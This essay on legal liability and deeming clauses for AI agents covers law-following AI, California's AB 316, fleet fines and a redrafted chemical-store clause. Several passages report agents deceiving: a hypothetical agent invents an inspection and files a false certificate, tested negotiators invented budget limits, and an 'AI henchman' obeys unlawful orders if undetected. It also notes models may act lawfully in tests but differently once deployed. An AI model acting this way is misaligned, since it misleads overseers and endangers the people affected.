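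Gervais and Nay do not extend this approach to criminal guilt, because an AI system cannot deserve blame or suffer punishment. They would instead ask whether a human recklessly deployed the system or deliberately avoided learning how it behaved. They support this with two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent that repeatedly encountered technical failures never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A company that knows of such results cannot easily claim that an agent's dishonesty was a complete surprise. But people often bluff about budgets too, so the negotiations are weaker evidence that an agent would invent a safety inspection.

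The factors are also untested in court. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the law firm Jones Walker, recommends them for organising a case but notes that they are not a recognised legal test.

### Duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would place legal duties directly on AI agents because they can read a law and change their behaviour accordingly. A knife cannot, but if it could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could reasonably require it to do so. They call an agent with duties but no rights a "legal actor". Young children are nearly the reverse, with rights but few duties.

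They suggest several ways to deal with the mental element. A court could presume that an agent knows any information it received, which here would include the missing inspection report. It could also examine the agent's written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its answer. A legislature could create a separate offence for AI agents that has no mental element. An agent would commit it by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

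The contractor's agent would probably have broken the law under any of these approaches. It has no money to pay a fine, so O'Keefe and colleagues would also require developers and users to ensure that their agents follow the law. Finding that the agent did wrong would still be useful, because an employer is automatically liable for an employee only if the employee committed a legal wrong. If an agent cannot commit one, the contractor could argue that it is not liable either. *Superintelligence and Law* raises a similar difficulty about a founder who staffs an entire company with AI agents.

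*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) proposes giving the agent something to lose. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, but they have their own assets and regulators can sanction them. An AI agent could similarly have a separate pool of money for fines and damages, and a regulator could withdraw its permission to operate. The pool would guarantee some compensation after a hospital fire, but companies would be tempted to put too little in it. It therefore protects victims only if the contractor remains liable for the rest.

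*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* argues for going beyond duties because the law may become incoherent if it treats every future system as an object. Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument" that could let humans shift blame onto machines. Their argument is stronger in the case of the false certificate, because making the agent a person would not give it any money or show who had failed to supervise it.

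### The excuse California removed

The California Legislature took a narrower approach in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives 1 January 2026 as the rule's start date and lists misdiagnosis and defamation as examples of harms it could cover.

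If the hospital were in California and patients injured in a fire there sued the contractor, AB 316 would prevent the contractor from defending itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The contractor could still argue that proper fireproofing would not have prevented the injuries, that nobody could have foreseen a made-up inspection, or that the engineer shares the blame. The patients would also have to prove negligence, fraud or some other legal wrong, because AB 316 does not create strict liability. Nor does it give anyone the knowledge that fraud requires, and it has no effect on a prosecution.

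The excuse was probably already weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, notes that Californians were already responsible for harm they caused through a lack of ordinary care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and it needed no special statute to do so.

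AB 316 would matter more if California also deemed AI systems to hold human roles. In civil cases, it would prevent a company from arguing that the system is responsible instead, an argument that Texas's driving clause encourages.

### The human whose name is on the form

After a fire, investigators would find only one human name on the false certificate, the site manager's. Madeleine Elish, the anthropologist who introduced the term "moral crumple zone", worried that people in this position protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

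Such cases are hard to judge because the person nearest the machine may be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised this, but they also found that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly and that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

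It is reasonable to hold the site manager responsible for not instructing the agent to stop when a document was missing, if he had the authority and technical means to do so. But it is unreasonable to treat him as having made every statement the agent made, which is what a deeming clause would do if it attributed each certificate to the named manager. Making the company the certifier would ease this problem. Britain similarly gives the person in a self-driving car immunity for how the car drives. Such immunity should not protect a manager who learned that the agent was inventing inspections and let it continue.

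Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that human and AI contributions are often impossible to separate, and therefore favour strict or no-fault liability for the business in civil cases. Injured patients would receive compensation without having to prove the manager was at fault. Strict liability is a poor basis for prison, however, so criminal law would still need a person who had done something wrong.

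### Prison, disqualification and the fleet's licence

If the site manager had knowingly lied about the inspection, he could have gone to prison and lost his career. O'Keefe and colleagues note that convicted felons generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces. A regulator could order the contractor to stop using its agent, but the contractor might install a slightly different version the next day. Suspending the underlying model everywhere would be far more severe because it could disrupt thousands of businesses that did nothing wrong.

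A company that can only pay for a traffic violation does not face the risk to license and employment that a human driver does. In California, a speeding conviction normally adds one point to a driver's record. The DMV sends a warning after two points in 12 months and a notice of intent to suspend after three. Four points bring a year's probation, including a six-month suspension. A draft policy from UCLA (2026) would also bar anyone with four points from employment as a driver.

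Suppose a driver covers 12,000 miles in a year and gets four $250 speeding tickets. A robotaxi company runs 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles and speed equally often, and it pays the same fine each time.

| | Driver | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in a year | 12,000 | 50 million |
| Speeding tickets | 4 | About 16,700 |
| Total fines | $1,000 | About $4.2 million |
| Fines per mile | 8.3 cents | 8.3 cents |
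| Suspension | Six months | None |

The fine per mile is the same for the fleet as for the driver, though the fleet's total looks enormous. The company could add the fine to its fares and keep operating, whereas the driver has to stop driving.

Treating the whole fleet as one driver would not solve this, because the fleet would collect four points in about two hours. Even a fleet that sped a hundred times less often would reach the limit within nine days, so the rule would take a very safe service off the road. A fleet would need a limit based on violations per mile. The version of the existing law in Public.Law's *CA Veh Code Section 12810.5* already requires the department to consider a driver's mileage if the driver requests a hearing.

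Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco show how quickly a fleet's violations add up. Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to figures that Gazetteer SF obtained from the city's transport agency for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) repeats the figures. The fines for these 8,309 tickets came to $957,008, about $115 each. Waymo received only 589 tickets in 2024, but its fleet has since grown and now exceeds 1,200 cars in the Bay Area. The tickets are not evidence of dangerous driving and carry no licence points, which the California DMV reserves for unsafe driving and accidents for which the driver is responsible.

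Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that 577 of the tickets came from a single address near a tourist pier. He argues in the company's defense that its cars stop for passengers and can rarely find a legal space nearby. A human taxi driver has the same problem, but might start avoiding that address after a few tickets. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* reports that 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations in the city were for tow-away zones, which suggests that the cars share one fault. The company could correct such a fault in every car at once, whereas suspending a human driver improves only that person's driving. But fines of around $12,000 a week may give the company little reason to fix it quickly.

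*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for humans may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but damaging at the speed or scale of AI. For example, one car stopping briefly at a bus stop is a nuisance, but a whole fleet using the stop as a pick-up point can disrupt the bus service.

### Refusing an order and reporting it

Suppose instead that the contractor's director knows there was no inspection and orders someone to certify it anyway. A human clerk does not have to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and that following orders does not excuse the agent from personal liability. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. The clerk might refuse out of fear of prosecution or concern for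 the patients. An AI agent that treats the law only as a risk to its user, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", would file the certificate if it judged that nobody would find out.

They are most concerned about government. In their example, a prisoner will lose his eyesight without daily medicine, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment as punishment. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he cannot sue it because it is not a "person." The state may be immune, and the medical staff are not to blame because the note deceived them.

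Attributing the system's act to a named official would give the prisoner someone to sue, but he might still lose the case. The constitutional rule requires deliberate indifference, which means the official knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. An official who had never heard of the prisoner could deny knowing of the risk, just as the site manager could deny knowing about the inspection.

O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore keep AI agents out of certain government roles unless their developers or users could show that the agents refuse unlawful orders. Reliable refusal could protect people better than human conscience often does. Jeffrey Stephan was free to stop signing affidavits he had not read, but he signed thousands each month. Hernandez Delgado doubts that anyone can yet guarantee such reliability, because a model may behave lawfully during tests and differently once in use.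 A model may also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, the contractor's agent might avoid a false statement by certifying that the "inspection process is complete" after two unanswered emails.

Human refusal is also useful because it is unpredictable. A director who asks ten clerks to falsify certificates cannot be sure that all ten will agree, or that they will all keep quiet. Ten copies of the same agent will probably respond alike, so one change to their instructions could remove every refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that coups are harder to carry out when they need many soldiers and officials to cooperate.

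Reporting wrongdoing is harder to replace than refusing to take part in it. The False Claims Act lets a person who exposes a false claim sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and it protects employees from retaliation. An AI agent cannot bring such a lawsuit or own the reward, and it has no job to protect. Its user may also be able to stop it from contacting anyone outside the company. Developers could make the agent report to the authorities automatically, but a model that misread one kind of document might accuse thousands of innocent customers.

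Automation can also leave the remaining humans with less to report. In the hospital case, the engineer knew she had not inspected the fireproofing, but she could not have reported the false certificate because she never saw it.

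## Drafting a deeming clause that accounts for every duty

In the hospital case, automation removed a possible witness, although nobody had decided to remove one. A drafter can prevent many such oversights by filling in a duty table before settling a clause's wording.

### A bare clause for 400 stores

Suppose a statute requires a competent person at every chemical store. That person must be present, inspect the store hourly, order an evacuation if there is danger, sign the log and answer for failures. A company with 400 stores wants one AI system, connected to cameras and gas sensors, to fill the role at all of them. The legislature passes a single sentence:

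> An approved monitoring system is deemed to be the competent person at any chemical store where the operator has installed it.

| Duty | What the system does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Be present | Watches through cameras and sensors | Lost: nobody is there to close a valve or help someone who collapses |
| Inspect hourly | Checks constantly, but only what its sensors measure | Lost: nobody answers for a blocked sensor |
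| Order evacuation | Sounds an alarm | Lost: nobody answers if the alarm stays silent |
| Sign the log | Records its own readings | Lost: no human vouches for the entries |
| Answer for failures | Nothing | Lost: prosecutors cannot charge a machine |

The system may inspect more reliably than a person would, but nobody has a duty to inspect. General workplace safety law might still make the company liable, but the company and its workers would learn whether it does only after an accident.

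### When the fiction applies

The bare clause applies wherever the operator has installed the system, even when the system is switched off. A better trigger is a fact that changes when the protection does, such as whether the system is receiving live readings from every required sensor. An inspector who proved that a sensor was dead would then show that the fiction did not apply at the time. Under the bare clause, the same proof might make no difference, because a court could treat the fiction as conclusive.

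The clause must also give someone authority to put a store under the system. Otherwise, a local manager could do it just by installing the equipment. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) tells Australian agencies to specify who may arrange for an automated system and who controls it. The shorter 2026 version omits much of this detail and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for current requirements.

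The conditions set out what the system must be able to do. Without them, a cheap camera might qualify. They should apply for as long as the system is in use, because a change in the law can make an unchanged system unlawful. In Australia, a welfare system stopped some job seekers' payments after the law had changed and the software had not. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that some of the scheme's most severe automated penalties would resume in late October, while advocates complained that the government had not shown how it had fixed the problems. A clause should therefore state what evidence an operator needs before restarting a suspended system.

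An Australian law limits what a program may decide in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force, and Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains the bill as it stood in July. Before a program can exercise discretion or judgment, the agency's chief executive must publish a decision tree. Some listed circumstances always lead to "yes" and others always to "no", and a human decides any case that fits neither list.

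Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) object in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that fixed categories cannot capture the complex needs of disabled people, and that parliament cannot veto the decision tree. A decision tree suits gas readings better. A normal reading goes in the log, a reading above a set level triggers an evacuation, and anything unusual goes to a human.

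The drafter should make some rules, such as deadlines for log entries, separate duties of the operator with their own penalties, rather than conditions of the fiction. If a late log entry ended the fiction, the store would have no competent person, even though the workers were just as safe as before.

### What the fiction covers and who bears the rest

The definition in *Verrette* ties a fiction to a particular purpose, but the bare clause states no purpose. If another rule requires two competent persons to be in the store during a delivery, the company could count the system as one of them. Texas created a similar risk when it replaced "solely" with "including" in its driving law.

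A fiction meant to protect people can harm them if it applies too widely. The NDIS memorandum explains that a program's action counts "for all purposes" as the chief executive's, which preserves people's rights of appeal. But existing law bars the chief executive from reviewing their own decisions, and the bill as introduced allowed only the chief executive to replace a program's action. Brennan and colleagues concluded that applicants might lose internal review, in which another official reconsiders the case. The July memorandum says that review rights are unchanged. A provision naming the official who conducts the internal review would remove any doubt.

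The Office of Parliamentary Counsel recommended in 2025 that drafters list the provisions under which a system may act and consider excluding some functions, such as reviewing other decisions. The choice between "deem" and "apply" also affects which provisions carry over. Department of Justice Canada gives the example of a pension law for public servants. Deeming other workers to be public servants brings in only the provisions that mention public servants, whereas stating that the law applies to those workers brings in all of it.

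The clause must then name someone to bear the duties that remain. At the chemical stores, the obvious choice is the operator, because it chose the system, keeps the savings and can pay a fine. But someone must also be able to go into a store and turn off a pump, so the clause should require a human on call with the power to close the store. One human responsible for all 400 stores would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over, so the clause should limit how many stores each person covers.

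### Records, correction and expiry

After an explosion, investigators would need to know what the sensors reported and which version of the software was running. If the clause doesn't mention records, the system's log may be the only evidence of how well it performed, and the operator could delete it. Some harm from chemicals also takes decades to appear, so American employers must generally keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for 30 years.

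Some information is needed before anything goes wrong. Fire crews, for example, should know that a store has no human inside to meet them. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment to the bill that requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start.

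Without a power to correct errors, a wrong output can keep its legal effect after everyone knows it is wrong. A narrow power can be almost as bad. Under section 495B of the Migration Act, officials must certify that the program malfunctioned before they can correct an error. The NDIS bill is wider and lets the chief executive replace any automated action that is not the "correct or preferable" one, for instance because the data were incomplete. But only the chief executive can do so, and Brennan and colleagues, who expect backlogs, point out that the chief executive has no duty to consider requests. The 2025 guidance asked drafters to consider both such a duty and a time limit.

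A needless evacuation at a chemical store stops work for an afternoon, but a wrong all-clear can kill people. Anyone should therefore be able to order an evacuation, but only a competent human should be able to end one.

Neither version of the Australian guidance mentions expiry. The NDIS bill provides for an independent review, alongside another that must begin in October 2027. However, automation is not named among the topics the review must cover, and the power to automate continues whatever the reviewers find. An expiry date makes the operator persuade the legislature that the fiction should continue. By contrast, under the Cicero Institute's automatic licence, a company benefits when the regulator fails to act.

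An expiry date works only if people could take over the role again. Staffing one store day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees, so 400 stores would need nearly 1,700. If the operator had dismissed them all, the legislature would have little choice but to renew the clause. It could more easily refuse if the operator had to keep a realistic plan for restaffing and the legal fiction ended at a few stores at a time.

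### One failure at every store

Suppose each human competent person fails to supervise their store on one day in 100, independently of the others. The AI system fails on only one day in 1,000, but on that day it fails at every store.

| | 400 humans | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsupervised stores per day | 400 × 1/100 = 4 | 400 × 1/1,000 = 0.4 |
| Unsupervised stores on a typical day | About 4 | 0 |
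| Unsupervised stores on the worst day in about three years | About 12 | 400 |

If these failures were unrelated to accidents, the shared system would be safer, because each store would go unsupervised a tenth as often. But a power cut could disable the system and the stores' ventilation together, so supervision would disappear just when a leak became more likely. A company would also run out of replacements, because it can usually find four people at short notice but not 400.

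The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2026 note and its predecessor both identify a risk that automation could produce many wrong decisions in a short period, but neither suggests limiting how many cases a single fault can affect. Parliament of Australia's memorandum warns of invalid outcomes "at scale" and relies on testing, audits and monitoring to prevent them. Those measures make a shared failure less likely but do not limit how many decisions it affects.

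For the chemical stores, the clause can require equipment at each site that detects leaks, sounds an alarm and shuts the store down without relying on the shared system. This equipment can be crude, because it only has to stop work and get people out. It must have its own power and software, or a fault that disables the shared system could disable it too.

An update could also make the system misread a gas while it appears to work normally. Local alarms might catch a large leak but miss slow exposure. If the operator may install each new version at no more than 20 stores for the first two weeks, a bad update caught in that period affects at most 20 stores instead of 400.

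### The clause redrafted

The redraft no longer calls the system a competent person. It deems only the requirement of presence to be satisfied and gives the other duties to someone who can bear them:

1. **Trigger.** A chemical store is deemed to have a competent person present while an approved system supervises it, if the operator has given the regulator written notice for that store.
2. **Conditions.** A system supervises a store only while:
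   - (a) it receives live readings from every required sensor;
   - (b) separate equipment at the store, with its own power and software, can detect a leak, sound an alarm and shut the store down; and
   - (c) a competent human is on call who covers no more than 20 stores and has the power to close each of them.
3. **Loss of supervision.** When supervision ends, the store must shut down and everyone must leave. The operator does not breach the requirement of presence while the store stays shut. The store may reopen when a competent human has checked it and either supervision has resumed or a competent human stays there.
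4. **Purposes.** Subsection 1 applies only to the requirement of presence. A system is not a competent person for any other purpose.
5. **Remaining duties.** The operator must ensure hourly inspection through the system and daily inspection by a competent human, order an evacuation when there is danger, and keep the log. It must run each new version of the software at no more than 20 stores for 14 days before installing it elsewhere. An operator that breaches this subsection is liable to a fine, whether or not anyone knew of the breach. The human on call answers only for their own conduct.
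6. **Records.** The operator must keep exposure readings for 30 years, and all other readings and every version of the software for six.
7. **Correction.** Anyone may order an evacuation, and only a competent human may end one. A competent human must correct any log entry shown to be wrong and preserve the original.
8. **Expiry.** This section expires after three years. The operator must keep a plan for staffing every store from that date, and the regulator must publish a report on failures six months before it.

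Condition 2(b) protects people when the shared system fails. All 400 stores shut down, and the 20 or more humans on call check and reopen them in turn. That could take a day or longer and cost the operator a lot of money, so the operator has a reason to keep the system working.

A new duty table would move inspection, evacuation, the log and most of the liability to the operator. Continuous human presence would still end, but the legislature would have chosen to give it up. A worker who collapses between daily inspections might wait longer for help, and legislators could decide that this is unacceptable where people work alone. Prison would also become less likely, because subsection 5 relies mainly on fines.

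### Repealing the requirement openly

Little of the fiction now remains, and the legislature could remove the rest. It could repeal the rule about competent persons and require the operator of every chemical store to detect leaks, evacuate people and keep records, by whatever means the operator chooses. The Department of Justice Canada advises drafters to use "deem" only when a legal fiction is necessary. It also says the best way to change how another law applies is generally to amend that law or copy its relevant provisions into the new one.

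Openly repealing the human role requirement spares judges from deciding how far a legal fiction extends. It also makes legislators say publicly that no human needs to be present, which a deeming clause lets them avoid. And the new duties would not depend on a description of today's technology.

However, repeal would also let the operator of a small store with one employee and no sensors send that employee home, unless the legislature kept the old rule for stores without an approved system. Fire codes and insurance contracts might still refer to a "competent person" after the law had abolished that role. Sometimes the drafter cannot amend the original rule, as countries found with the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic. Repeal is also harder to reverse than a deeming clause, because the old requirement returns automatically when the clause expires.

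A repeal can also remove duties by accident. A drafter who lists the new duties from memory can forget that the competent person used to unlock the gate for the fire brigade. Under a deeming clause, a court might treat that task as an inevitable part of the role and look for someone to perform it. After a repeal, the court has no role to interpret, so the duty table matters even more.

For the 400 stores, it is better to start with the temporary clause, because nobody yet knows how often the system will fail. If it performs well for three years, the legislature should let the fiction expire and write the operator's duties directly into the statute. By then, drafters could also see from the record of failures which of the competent person's tasks the first duty table had missed.
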